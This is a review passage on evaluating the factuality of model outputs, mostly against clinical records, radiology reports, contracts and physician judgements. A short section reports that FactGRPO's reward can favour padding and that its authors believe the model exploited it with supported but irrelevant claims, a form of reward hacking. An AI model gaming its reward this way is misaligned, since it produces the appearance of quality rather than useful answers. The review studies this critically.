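Amatya and colleagues then used each of the five methods to train the same model, Llama 3.1 8B. They tested the trained models on 1,817 short questions, 495 biography prompts and a set of 253 general instructions called Alpaca-Fact. They used VeriScore to check the long responses against web search results. They also calculated precision with no credit for claims that a language model classified as irrelevant to the prompt.

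| Model | Biography precision | Biography precision, relevant claims only | Alpaca-Fact precision | Alpaca-Fact precision, relevant claims only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.351 | 0.283 | 0.618 | 0.491 |
| FLAME | 0.338 | 0.294 | 0.621 | 0.500 |
| FactAlign | 0.343 | 0.284 | 0.598 | 0.484 |
| KnowRL | 0.281 | 0.237 | 0.582 | 0.471 |
| FactGRPO | 0.342 | 0.301 | 0.624 | 0.471 |
| FAITH | 0.374 | 0.372 | 0.101 | 0.097 |

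No method was significantly better than the untrained model overall. Two gains on long responses were statistically significant, both on biographies after relevance filtering. FAITH gained precision, which reflects its one-sentence biographies, and FactGRPO had an F1@20 of 0.342, compared with 0.325 for the untrained model. Raising $K$ from 20 to 23 made FactGRPO's gain insignificant. On TruthfulQA, a set of short questions about common misconceptions, FactGRPO lost about 18 points of accuracy and FAITH lost about 25.

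Relevance filtering lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on Alpaca-Fact for every model that gave long answers. These drops are probably too large, because a human check confirmed only 55% of the filter's removals.

FactGRPO's reward can favor padding over a relevant answer. When one version of the model was asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez, it said it had no information on him and described what garden designers do. The response earned 0.93 for factuality. The bonus for relevance is at most 0.1, so a relevant answer that earned 0.80 for factuality would have earned a lower total reward.

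Of FactGRPO's biographies, 36% contained supported but irrelevant claims. Amatya and colleagues treat this as evidence that the model exploited its reward, but the figure is at the bottom of the range for the methods that answered at length. The untrained model also lost more precision to the biography filter than FactGRPO did, although FactGRPO lost the most on Alpaca-Fact. The evidence that the reward favors padding is therefore much stronger than the evidence that this training run increased padding.

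The retest also doesn't rule out that the original FactGRPO gains were real. Amatya and colleagues trained for 400 steps instead of about 3,700 and adjusted a small set of added parameters rather than the whole model. Their FactAlign retraining left out general-purpose data that the original method used, and their reinforcement learning for FAITH covered about a fifth of its data. They trained each method only once, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary between training runs. When they ran the scoring twice on the same responses, it extracted identical lists of claims less than half the time.

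## Checking text against a single record: clinical notes, radiology reports and legal documents

When a model summarizes one patient's hospital stay, the reference corpus has to be that patient's file. Medical literature can help check general advice, but it can't show which drug this patient received or why. The evaluator therefore checks whether the summary is *faithful*, meaning supported by the record, rather than medically true.

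As with any reference corpus, a supported statement can still be false. If a file lists a penicillin allergy that the patient never had, a summary that repeats the allergy is faithful to the file but wrong.

### How VeriFact works

Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, check text about a patient against the notes in that patient's electronic health record. They tested their system on the "brief hospital course", the part of a discharge summary that recounts the stay. It works in four steps:

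1. **Splitting.** Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model, splits the summary into claims. It also splits the patient's earlier notes and stores the results as a searchable list of facts.
2. **Retrieval.** For each claim, a search by both wording and meaning finds related facts, and another model can reorder them. Up to 50 facts go to the verifier, along with details such as the type of note each one came from.
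3. **Judgement.** Llama labels the claim "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Not Addressed". "Not Supported" covers contradicted and partly supported claims, while "Not Addressed" means that the facts don't mention the matter.
4. **Reporting.** The system gives the share of claims with each label and a reason for every verdict.

One generated summary described a 77-year-old man with an infected bile duct. VeriFact found support for 27 of the summary's 30 claims, rejected two and labelled one, about vomiting, "Not Addressed". One of the rejected claims was that he needed a breathing tube because his septic shock was worsening. According to the nursing notes, staff inserted the tube for a procedure and removed it soon afterwards. The claim is medically plausible, so checking it against a textbook would not have exposed the error.

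Splitting clinical text into claims can also distort it. Another summary listed several tests and then the conditions they had ruled out. Llama extracted the claim that an ultrasound of the heart showed no infection around the eyes, which that test cannot show.

The number of retrieved facts had the largest effect on VeriFact's accuracy. In one of the best configurations, its agreement with clinicians on claims from generated summaries rose from 70.9% with five facts to 85.3% with 25 and 88.8% with 50. MedScore's acceptance rate also rose with more passages, but it was unclear how much of that rise came from accepting false claims. For VeriFact, the clinicians' labels show that the extra evidence made the verdicts more accurate.

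### VeriFact's agreement with clinicians

The test used 100 patients from MIMIC-III, a database of anonymized records from a Boston hospital. Each patient had a hospital course written by a clinician and another generated by Llama. Chung and colleagues split both kinds into claims and, separately, into sentences, which gave 13,290 statements. (The final release, *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026), contains 13,070.)

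Three clinicians from a group of 25, all co-authors on the study, labelled each statement without knowing whether a person or a model had written the summary. The group spent 1,618 hours on this, or about two and a half minutes per label. The majority label became the reference, and additional clinicians settled the 478 cases in which all three disagreed.

| Agreement (%) | Generated notes: claims | Generated notes: sentences | Human-written notes: claims | Human-written notes: sentences |
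|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians with one another | 88.5 | 84.7 | 73.3 | 66.6 |
| VeriFact with the reference labels | 88.8 | 92.7 | 64.9 | 66.8 |
| VeriFact, with the two negative labels merged | 89.3 | 92.8 | 79.2 | 78.5 |

The VeriFact figures are the best results from 72 configurations, although several others came close.

VeriFact and the clinicians perform almost equally well on claims. Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact exceeds the average clinician's ability to check facts, but they compare its 92.7% on sentences with the clinicians' 88.5% on claims.

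Even that comparison favours VeriFact, because it measures the system against a majority vote of clinicians but each clinician against one other clinician. A majority vote is easier to agree with because it removes many individual mistakes. If clinicians make mistakes independently and choose between two labels, their agreement rates imply that a fourth clinician would match the majority on about 93% of claims and 90% of sentences. By this rough estimate, VeriFact is slightly worse than a clinician on claims and slightly better on sentences.

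Clinicians agreed least on the statements most likely to contain errors. For claims from generated notes that at least one clinician labelled "Not Supported", average agreement between pairs of clinicians was 34%. When one of three clinicians rejects a claim and the other two accept it, agreement is 33%, so unanimous rejections must have been uncommon. The high overall agreement comes mostly from supported claims, so it is weak evidence that VeriFact reliably catches errors.

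### Why human-written notes are harder to check

The clinicians who wrote the original summaries knew things that MIMIC-III doesn't contain. The database has notes from intensive care and reports on scans and heart tests, but it lacks notes from other wards and outpatient clinics. The clinicians could also talk to the patient. Llama had only the notes in the database, so the database supported much more of its summaries than of the clinicians'.

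Clinicians also write in fragments and instructions. In human-written notes, 19.8% of sentences contained no statement that could be true or false. Rewriting the text as claims reduced this share to 0.4%.

Much of VeriFact's disagreement with the reference labels on human-written notes was over which negative label to use. It often labeled claims "Not Supported" that clinicians had labeled "Not Addressed". Merging the two labels raised agreement on claims in these notes from 64.9% to 79.2%, but raised it by only half a percentage point for generated notes.

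This matters if clinicians edit a generated draft, because they may add information from the bedside that the record lacks. Chung and colleagues expect agreement on claims to fall from 88.8% towards 79.2% in that case, even with merged labels. A hospital that tests VeriFact only on unedited drafts could overestimate how well it will work on the final notes.

### How much of a doctor's summary the notes support

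A full discharge summary also covers what should happen next, such as medication changes and follow-up appointments. Earlier notes may not mention these plans at all. Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026), in *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, measured how much of these summaries the earlier notes support, using 200 hospital stays from MIMIC-III. Their method, FairSumEval, uses an open OpenAI model called GPT-OSS 120B in three stages:

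1. It extracts facts from the doctor's summary and from a generated one.
2. It checks whether the notes given to the generating model fully support each fact.
3. It checks whether the other summary also contains the fact.

| Author of the summaries | Facts | Supported by the notes | Share supported (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 33,522 | 6,301 | 18.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10,417 | 6,814 | 65.4 |
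| Med42 70B, a medical model | 11,900 | 7,560 | 63.5 |

The 18.8% measures how much of the doctors' summaries a model could have found in the notes it received, not how accurate the doctors were. Those notes excluded laboratory results and medication orders in the record's structured data, so a correct drug dose could easily lack support in them. Doctors also wrote far more than the models did, and most of the additional facts had no support in the notes.

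In 86 of the 200 stays, the notes were too long for the models, so Dua and colleagues kept only the earliest notes. Support was even lower, at 14.3%, in the 114 stays where all the notes fitted, so the missing notes don't explain the low overall figure. Those 114 stays tend to have less documentation, which may have lowered their support.

Five clinicians each checked FairSumEval's support labels on four facts, and they agreed with 19 of the 20 labels. With so few facts, the 95% confidence interval for the agreement rate is wide, from 76.4% to 99.1%. The clinicians also agreed with 19 of 20 labels in the matching stage.

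This check doesn't show that 18.8% is accurate to within a few points. Half of the 20 facts checked were labelled "supported", compared with only about a fifth of the facts in the doctors' summaries. Errors among the unsupported labels therefore matter most, and the clinicians confirmed nine of the ten in the check. If a tenth of the unsupported labels in the doctors' summaries were wrong, the true share of supported facts would be about 27%. If the error rate were as high as the confidence interval for those ten labels allows, the share would be about half.

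In a larger audit, Claude Opus 4.6 rechecked 797 support labels and disagreed with 14% of the "unsupported" labels and 10% of the "supported" ones. If its verdicts were correct and the same rates applied to doctors' summaries, their share would be about 28%. The same correction would make Llama's about 64%, so the large difference between doctors and models would remain.

FairSumEval reports the overlap between the two summaries separately for supported and unsupported facts. For each group,

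$$\text{overlap} = \frac{M}{|R| + |G| - M}$$

where $|R|$ and $|G|$ are the numbers of facts in the doctor's summary and the generated one. $M$ is the average of two counts: the doctor's facts that appear in the generated summary, and the generated facts that appear in the doctor's. Llama's average overlap was 0.255 for supported facts and 0.030 for the rest.

ROUGE-L, a common measure of shared wording, correlated at 0.49 with Llama's overlap on unsupported facts but only 0.10 with its overlap on supported ones. Developers who train a model to raise ROUGE-L could therefore reward it more for guessing what a doctor would add than for summarizing the notes well.

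Some of these guesses may be right, since 946 of the 3,603 unsupported facts in Llama's summaries, or about a quarter, also appeared in the doctor's summary. A precision score based on the notes would count all 946 as errors.

### RadFact: testing support in both directions

VeriFact can't detect omissions, because it checks only what a summary contains. *MAIRA-2* (Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem for chest X-ray reports with a metric called RadFact, which compares a generated report with the one a radiologist wrote about the same X-ray.

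The generated report and the radiologist's report are first converted into lists of sentences, each describing a single finding. A language model, Llama 3 70B, then checks whether each sentence follows from the other report. Precision is the share of generated sentences that follow from the radiologist's report, and recall is the share of the radiologist's sentences that follow from the generated report.

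Suppose the radiologist lists fluid around the left lung, fluid around the right lung and an enlarged heart. A generated report whose only sentence mentions fluid around both lungs has a precision of 1, because that sentence follows from the first two findings. Its recall is 2/3, because it omits the enlarged heart. If the model also marks where findings appear on the image, RadFact can check those locations against the radiologist's.

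MAIRA-2, the report-writing model in the study, had 52.9% precision and 48.2% recall on the X-ray reports in MIMIC-CXR, a public collection. It had 74.1% precision and 72.8% recall on GR-Bench, a private collection.

The Llama verifier judged 92.0% of test sentences correctly, compared with 93.2% for GPT-4. On a separate set of reports in which radiologists had counted the errors, RadFact's combined precision and recall had a rank correlation of 0.59 with those counts. This makes the score useful for comparing reports, but it can still disagree with the radiologists on many individual reports.

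RadFact seems to be stricter than a radiologist. A chest specialist reviewed 20 random GR-Bench reports by MAIRA-2 and accepted 123 of the 135 sentences, or 91%, without changes. The small sample may explain some of the gap between this and the 74.1% precision measured by RadFact. But RadFact also rejects a finding that is visible on the X-ray if the first radiologist didn't mention it, and it gives no credit for a partly correct sentence.

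Fifteen of the specialist's 25 corrections were for missing findings, which precision alone would not have caught, so recall matters too. Only two of the 25 corrections were clinically significant, but RadFact gives a trivial omission the same weight as a dangerous one.

Converting reports into single-finding sentences can remove important information. Bannur and colleagues instructed a language model to leave out speculation and interpretation, such as a remark that a shadow might indicate pneumonia. In a test on MIMIC-CXR reports, only 3.4% of those that had mentioned pneumonia still did after conversion. If RadFact is given reports converted this way, it may never check whether a generated report wrongly suggested pneumonia or failed to mention it.

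### LeMAJ: answers about contracts

A contract is usually a more complete reference for its own terms than a medical file is for a patient. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues, 2025) checks answers to questions about contracts, using a method based on how four lawyers said they review such answers. The judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, receives the contract, the question and the answer, so it doesn't depend on a search to find the relevant clause.

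In a single prompt, the judge splits the answer into "legal data points" and labels each one correct, incorrect or irrelevant. It then adds any important points that are missing. The scores are

$$\text{correctness} = \frac{C}{C+I}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{C}{C+X}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{C}{C+M}$$

where $C$, $I$, $X$ and $M$ are the numbers of correct, incorrect, irrelevant and missing points. Precision here measures relevance instead of factual support. LeMAJ combines it with recall into a "relevance" score.

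In one example, an answer about payment terms made two correct points and one irrelevant one, but left out that the supplier could suspend services if the customer paid late. A customer might well want to know this, but the omission lowered only the answer's recall, which was 2/3, and its correctness was still 1.

Enguehard and colleagues compared LeMAJ's scores with lawyers' ratings of the same answers.

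| Correlation with lawyers' ratings | Company's own contracts | LegalBench contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.26 | 0.70 |
| Relevance | 0.37 | 0.35 |

Every other method in the comparison had lower correlations, none above 0.25. The 0.70 is probably inflated, though. Because the model had made so few mistakes, the researchers added 20 deliberately wrong or partly wrong answers to the 150 from LegalBench, a public legal benchmark. Obvious errors make it easier to separate good answers from bad ones.

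Errors are also so rare that a firm looking only at a judge's accuracy could adopt one that never flags a false statement. In one set of 2,144 points, lawyers labelled only 24 incorrect. Enguehard and colleagues trained a smaller model, Claude Haiku, to imitate these labels, and one version reached about 82% accuracy without labelling any point incorrect.

Splitting answers into points also helped lawyers agree about correctness. Their agreement on 150 answers rose from 0.77 with a five-point scale to 0.88 with LeMAJ. Their agreement about relevance hardly changed, from 0.53 to 0.54, probably because relevance depends on what each lawyer thinks the client needs.

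### When the record is wrong, outdated or silent

VeriFact treats everything in a patient's notes as true, but notes can contain misdiagnoses and misunderstandings. If a doctor corrects a mistake in a later note, the original remains in the file, and the search may still retrieve it. Clinicians also copy text from earlier notes, which can make one mistake look like several independent confirmations.

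VeriFact removes exact duplicates but keeps entries that differ slightly in wording. For the man with the infected bile duct, the verifier received one entry saying that he had a breathing tube "for the procedure" and another saying "for the procedures". If a hospital adds generated summaries to its records, an error that VeriFact misses could become evidence in the next check.

Facts can also change during a hospital stay. A patient may need a breathing tube on Monday and not on Wednesday, so a claim about the tube can be true or false depending on the date. VeriFact can sort the retrieved facts by time and show their dates. On average, the order and format of the facts made little difference to its accuracy, but could change individual verdicts.

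Chung and colleagues give the example of a claim that a patient became confused because he took Ambien, a sleeping pill, instead of methadone. When the verifier received seven facts in order of relevance, it rejected the claim because doctors had attributed the confusion to an infection. It accepted the claim when it received the same facts with dates, in chronological order, because a nurse had recorded that he took Ambien. The second verdict was probably wrong, because the nurse's note shows that he took the pill but not that it caused the confusion.

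"Not Addressed" is the hardest verdict to interpret. The model may have invented the claim, a clinician may have added something new, or the missing information could be in another part of the record. If a patient is new to a hospital and their earlier records haven't arrived, VeriFact could give this label to most of an accurate medical history.

As with an actress's list of films, a claim's absence from the source is strong evidence of an error only if the source should be complete. A full list of the drugs given during a hospital stay could show whether a patient received an antibiotic, but in these studies VeriFact and FairSumEval searched only clinical notes.

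## How far the scores track medical accuracy and harm

A claim-level metric for medical text could pass three tests, and each needs its own evidence:

1. Its verdicts on single claims match those of medical experts.
2. Its scores rank whole answers as experts would rank them.
3. Its scores predict harm, so that people who follow a low-scoring answer are more likely to get hurt.

A verifier could judge every claim correctly and still rank answers badly if doctors care mostly about what an answer leaves out. It could also rank most answers well and miss the rare one that seriously harms someone. There is decent evidence on how accurately verifiers judge claims, as long as the question is whether a source supports the claim. Evidence on whether the scores rank answers as doctors would is mixed, and nobody seems to have directly tested whether they catch the rare harmful answer.

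### Verdicts on single claims

Clinicians mostly agreed with VeriFact and FairSumEval about whether a patient's notes support a claim. *MedProbeBench* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) checked claims against medical literature instead. Seventeen AI systems wrote reference chapters with citations on 50 kinds of tumour, and GPT-4.1 judged whether the cited source supported each claim. To check GPT-4.1's judgements, three senior medical experts independently labelled 200 pairs of claims and references, and the majority label was the standard.

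GPT-4.1 had an F1 of 86.4% and a kappa of 0.79 against that standard. Its precision was 87.3%, so the experts judged about one in eight of the pairs it accepted to be unsupported. Its recall was 85.6%, so it rejected about one in seven of the pairs they judged to be supported.

This tests whether the cited reference supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. It also does not test the search for evidence, because every claim came with its reference attached.

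It is also somewhat unclear what the published scores measure. In the main text of *MedProbeBench*, the check is whether the claim and the source address the same specific topic. The prompt in the appendix is much stricter and requires evidence for the specific assertion. The experts' labels validate only the stricter version.

The most direct evidence on medical accuracy comes from MedSNIP, where the strongest model had an F1 of only 0.32 on small claims that physicians had labelled false. This isn't directly comparable with the 86.4% figure, because the models had no documents to consult and the F1 measures performance on false claims rather than supported ones. Still, it is a reason not to assume that good agreement about citations means good detection of medical errors.

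### What MedScore lacks

No physician has labelled the claims MedScore extracted from AskDocsAI or PUMA as true or false. Neither the hand check of ten answers nor the test used to choose the verifier measured whether the claims were true. If MedScore accepts 70% of the claims in a set of answers, the share that is actually true could be 60% or 90%.

In the first version of the MedScore paper, Huang and colleagues wrote that the factuality score "is not a stable indicator of generation quality". In the published version, they instead wrote that FActScore underestimates factuality and VeriScore overestimates it. Supporting either claim requires a true factuality value for comparison, which the paper doesn't have.

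The first is still plausible, because most claims from FActScore's prompt were badly formed. The argument for the second is weaker. Huang and colleagues reason that VeriScore extracts fewer claims and so divides by a smaller number, but the number of supported claims shrinks too. With MedCorp as the reference, VeriScore's score was two points lower than MedScore's.

Huang and colleagues warn that their method needs rigorous clinical validation and ethical review before clinical use. They also acknowledge that it measures accuracy but not completeness.

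In a proper validation, physicians would label a random sample of both accepted and rejected claims, and they would see the patient's question and the full answer as they did so. A later study used MedScore to split 540 answers into claims, and because clinicians marked the errors in those answers, they are closer to the data such a validation needs.

### How firm the experts' standard is

Physicians' labels are also uncertain. OpenAI's HealthBench contains 5,000 health conversations and physician-written criteria for judging the answers. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians of whether an answer met a criterion. Usually two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed in 22.5% of the 29,511 cases.

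Much of that agreement could be due to chance, because the physicians said "met" 77% of the time. Two people answering "met" at random at that rate would disagree in about 35% of cases. By this rough calculation, agreement corrected for chance is just under 0.4, about half of the 0.79 in *MedProbeBench*.

About 70% of the requirements in these criteria describe what an answer should be like, and the rest concern facts or procedures, according to a vote of three language models. Agreement on plainly factual claims could be a good deal higher, so it would be wrong to conclude that doctors dispute a fifth of medical facts.

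The pattern of disagreement among physicians is useful for designing validation studies. Very little of it came from some physicians being stricter than others. They tended to agree on clearly good and clearly bad answers and to disagree on borderline ones, partly because a near-unanimous verdict leaves little room for disagreement. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when a question lacked necessary context or was ambiguously worded, but genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect.

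This suggests that people who label isolated claims will disagree more than people who also see the patient's details. But context accounted for only about 3% of the variation, and most of the disagreement was specific to the case and remains unexplained.

Experts can disagree even when they are given the same evidence. In *Decide less, communicate more* (2025), five experts each checked the same five medical claims against abstracts of research papers. Agreement stayed low even after several rounds of improvements to the task. In 20 of the 25 judgements, the expert found no relevant abstract. A metric that forces a "True" or "False" verdict would still score such claims, although the experts would have declined to judge them.

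### Ranking whole answers

*FActBench* (Afzal, Vladika and Matthes, 2025), a medical benchmark unrelated to the similarly named search method, compared average scores with expert ratings. Eight people with medical backgrounds rated the factual correctness of 80 generated texts from 1 to 100, with two raters for each text. The table compares the raters' averages with those of FActScore and a joint vote, which accepts a claim only if a prompted language model and a smaller classifier both accept it. The joint vote used the source document as well as Wikipedia, while FActScore used only Wikipedia.

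| Type of text | Experts | FActScore | Joint vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of research papers | 84.0 | 54.8 | 83.5 |
| Summaries for lay readers | 88.7 | 52.5 | 88.9 |
| Answers written from supplied evidence | 87.3 | 38.4 | 83.0 |
| Answers written from memory | 62.7 | 71.3 | 31.3 |

FActScore ranked the four kinds of text in almost the reverse of the experts' order. It gave its highest score to answers written from memory, which the experts rated lowest. This is probably because it checked claims against Wikipedia, which doesn't contain most of the details in a summary of a specific research paper.

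The joint vote came within five points of the experts' scores on the first three kinds of text but was 31 points too low on the fourth, answers from memory, which is the closest of the four to a chatbot answering a patient. Afzal and colleagues say that the joint vote correlates best with expert judgement, but they report only these four averages, which can't show whether a metric can tell a good answer from a bad one within the same task.

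A much larger comparison found no relationship. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, submitted 3,611 HealthBench questions to Google in September 2026 and collected the AI Overviews, the generated answers above the search results. A classifier checked whether the cited pages supported each statement, and GPT-4.1 graded the same overviews against the physicians' criteria.

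After correcting for the classifier's errors, Agnoli and colleagues estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the checkable statements. The share of supported statements in an overview had almost no correlation (0.01) with the overview's accuracy and completeness. Overviews without citations scored about as well as those with citations (40.4% and 39.2% of the available points).

Noise in the scores for individual overviews could have hidden a real relationship. The average overview had only three or four statements that the classifier could check, and the classifier agreed with people on just 81% of a sample. Such noise would shrink a correlation but wouldn't usually remove it completely. On short, single questions the correlation was still only 0.06.

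The larger problem is probably that the two scores measure different things. Of the points that the overviews lost on accuracy, 89% were for missing content and only 11% for incorrect statements. A score that checks the claims an answer makes can't be expected to track a grade based mostly on omissions. The overviews also cited their own sources, so a metric that searches a good medical corpus might still correlate better.

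*MedProbeBench* reports a rank correlation of 0.754 between GPT-4.1's and medical experts' ratings of broad qualities such as coverage and clinical usefulness. This doesn't validate the claim-level scores. The calculation also used averages for two groups of systems, chosen because one was clearly better than the other.

Overall quality may be the wrong target for a factuality score. *MORQA* (2025), which compares automatic metrics with 16,041 expert judgements of medical answers, concludes that a single score often mixes several kinds of quality. An answer that is accurate but incomplete and badly written has no obvious place in a single ranking.

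### Omissions

Manes, Ronn and colleagues (2024), in *K-QA*, measure omissions by having physicians decide in advance what an answer should contain. They collected 1,212 questions that patients had asked on K Health, an online clinic, and physicians wrote answers to 201 of them. GPT-4 drafted a breakdown of those answers into statements, and other physicians corrected it, producing 1,589 statements. These physicians marked 892 as "Must Have", meaning crucial to tell the patient, and 697 as "Nice to Have".

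Write $M$ for the must-have statements, $N$ for the nice-to-have ones and $y$ for the generated answer. The two measures are

$$\text{comprehensiveness}(y) = \frac{|\{s \in M : y \text{ entails } s\}|}{|M|}$$

$$\text{hallucination}(y) = |\{s \in M \cup N : y \text{ contradicts } s\}|$$

The first is a form of recall that ignores optional details. The second counts contradictions, although Manes and colleagues call it a rate.

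In one example, a physician stated that taking Buspar and Zoloft together may increase the risk of serotonin syndrome, a dangerous drug reaction. The model answered that there were no known major interactions, which adds one to the hallucination count. If the model had left out interactions, the count would have stayed at zero and comprehensiveness would have fallen. FActScore's formula would not penalise the omission.

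The physicians also wrote statements that keep linked facts together. For high blood pressure in a patient with diabetes, one must-have statement recommends one of two drug types, ACE inhibitors or ARBs, "but not both". A splitter that made a separate claim for each drug type would produce two true claims but lose the warning against combining them.

K-QA has the opposite weakness to FActScore. If a model invents a fact on a subject that the physician's answer didn't mention, the invention doesn't contradict that answer, so K-QA doesn't penalize it. A careful evaluation would need both approaches.

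The method also depends on people agreeing about what an answer says. Three physicians labelled 398 statements as entailed, contradicted or neither, and pairs of them agreed on 83.2% (a kappa of 0.70). GPT-4 agreed with the majority on 83.0%. As with VeriFact, the model's figure is slightly inflated because it was compared with a majority vote rather than with individual physicians.

*Automated Evaluation can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses* (2025) uses a similar distinction for questions about hospital stays. Its strict score requires an answer to cite only the sentences in a patient's notes that annotators marked "essential", while its lenient score also gives credit for "supplementary" sentences.

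A system can score well on citations and still omit most of the reference claims. In *MedProbeBench*, the medical model Baichuan-M3-Plus had the best citation score of the 17 systems, 97.1%, but covered only 28.3% of the claims in the reference chapters. Coverage was lowest for treatment claims, averaging 19.2% across all systems.

Lists of required content can include more than a good answer needs. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) has 30 criteria for each of 2,500 Chinese medical cases. Physicians answered a sample of the cases, and other physicians judged that the answers met about ten of the 30 criteria on average. So an answer that misses two thirds of the criteria could still be what a competent doctor would write.

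### A tenfold dose error

Suppose two answers tell a parent how to treat a small child's fever, and each contains 20 claims. The first gets 19 right but gives ten times the correct dose of paracetamol, which could damage the child's liver. The second gives the correct dose but makes four harmless mistakes, such as giving the wrong year for when the drug first went on sale.

| Scoring rule | Dose error | Four harmless slips |
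|---|---|---|
| Every claim counts equally | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| The dose counts 20 times as much as any other claim | 0.49 | 0.90 |
| Any dangerous error fails the answer | Fail | Pass |

The second answer scores higher if the dose claim has any weight above 4, so using a weight matters more here than its exact value. If the verifier misses the error, the dangerous answer's score under the first rule rises to a perfect 1.

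*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) takes the third approach. It gives an answer the lowest accuracy grade if the answer contains even one false statement that could directly harm a patient, such as a wrong dose. This is closer to how a doctor would react, but it makes the grade depend heavily on a few verdicts. If a verifier wrongly rejected one correct dose, a good answer would get the lowest grade.

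Requiring a minimum number of correct points doesn't make a score reflect how serious an error is. Zheng and colleagues give no credit to an answer that meets fewer than ten of its 30 criteria, which lowers models' scores by about 20 points compared with a plain average. But each criterion has the same weight, and they acknowledge that their scores don't measure severity.

### Severity and harm in practice

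Errors in real medical text vary enough in severity for average scores to be misleading. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study by Asgari and colleagues, in which clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences from AI-written clinical notes. They marked about 190 sentences (1.47%) as hallucinated and judged that 44% of those could affect diagnosis or management. The score would be about 98.5% whether all 190 errors were trivial or all were serious.

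*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* examined summaries of 100 emergency visits written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and found that individual errors had a low potential for harm on average. A low average can still include a few dangerous mistakes. Both models are also now old.

Language models are worse at judging how risky a medical text is than at judging whether it is safe. In *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models* (Aali, Bikia and colleagues, 2025), 12 physicians sorted 840 AI-written medical texts into four levels of risk, from no need for review to a need for rewriting. Ten language models averaged an F1 of 66.2% when separating safe from unsafe texts, and 36.7% when choosing among the four levels. Training on texts with deliberately added errors raised these figures to 82.8% and 51.0%.

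Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, grade the actions an answer recommends rather than its individual claims. They based 100 cases on questions that family doctors had sent to specialists. For each case, three physicians rated a list of possible actions from 1 to 9, with 4,249 actions across all cases. A 9 means that omitting the action could cause severe harm, and a 1 means that taking it could. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it so.

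The 24 AI systems in the main comparison made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Doing nothing would have been a potentially severe error in 37% of cases. Omissions, such as failing to recommend an important test, made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Even a perfect version of MedScore would miss most of them in this setting, because it checks only the claims a response contains.

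That share may be lower for ordinary questions from patients. The cases called for comprehensive advice to another doctor, and Wu and colleagues note that their automatic grader often counts an action as missing when the answer only implies it. However, the grader agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another (kappas of 0.80 and 0.78).

Where physicians' criteria for Google's AI Overviews included a general check for factual errors, 93.4% of the overviews passed it. Where the criteria named a particular false or harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% of the overviews contained at least one, as did 28% of those that had passed the general check. One of the named claims was advice to test blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days.

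GPT-4.1 did all the grading, and nobody recorded whether any patient came to harm. The result also concerns a single pass-or-fail question, not a claim-level score. But it suggests that a metric needs to check answers against a list of the dangerous mistakes doctors expect on a given subject, which MedScore doesn't have.

*ReEvalMed* (2025) describes a more direct test of whether a metric responds to harm, using radiology reports. The test starts with rewordings that keep the meaning, then introduces a trivial error, one clinically important error, several important errors and finally a severe contradiction. A metric passes if its average score falls at every step. The same design would work for MedScore, with physicians grading altered doses and missing warnings. It would still measure only potential harm, since actual harm also depends on whether the patient follows the advice and whether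 a doctor or pharmacist intervenes.

### Reasons to use the scores anyway

Expert evaluation is slow and expensive. Writing, splitting and sorting the physicians' answers in K-QA took about 450 hours and cost nearly $30,000 for 201 questions, or about $147 each. MedScore checked roughly 3,600 claims from 300 answers in 76 minutes. A developer who changes a chatbot every week can run MedScore on every version, which would be impractical with doctors.

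The scores also come with a list of the claims that failed, so a reviewer can go straight to a suspicious dose instead of reading 300 answers in full. On AskDocsAI, the list would contain about a thousand claims, many of them true, but that is less than a third of the total.

MedScore gives a reviewer much more information than a broad rating from a language model does. The reviewer can open the passages behind a verdict and see, for example, that the search returned passages about the wrong patient group, or that the splitter dropped the words "for adults". They can then correct the verdict or repair that part of the system.

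A reviewer who reads only the rejected claims will miss any dangerous claims that the verifier accepted. It would be sensible for a clinician to also read a random sample of the accepted claims and every claim about doses, drug interactions or when to seek emergency care. Someone also has to read some complete answers alongside the questions, because a warning that an answer omits won't appear among the accepted or rejected claims.
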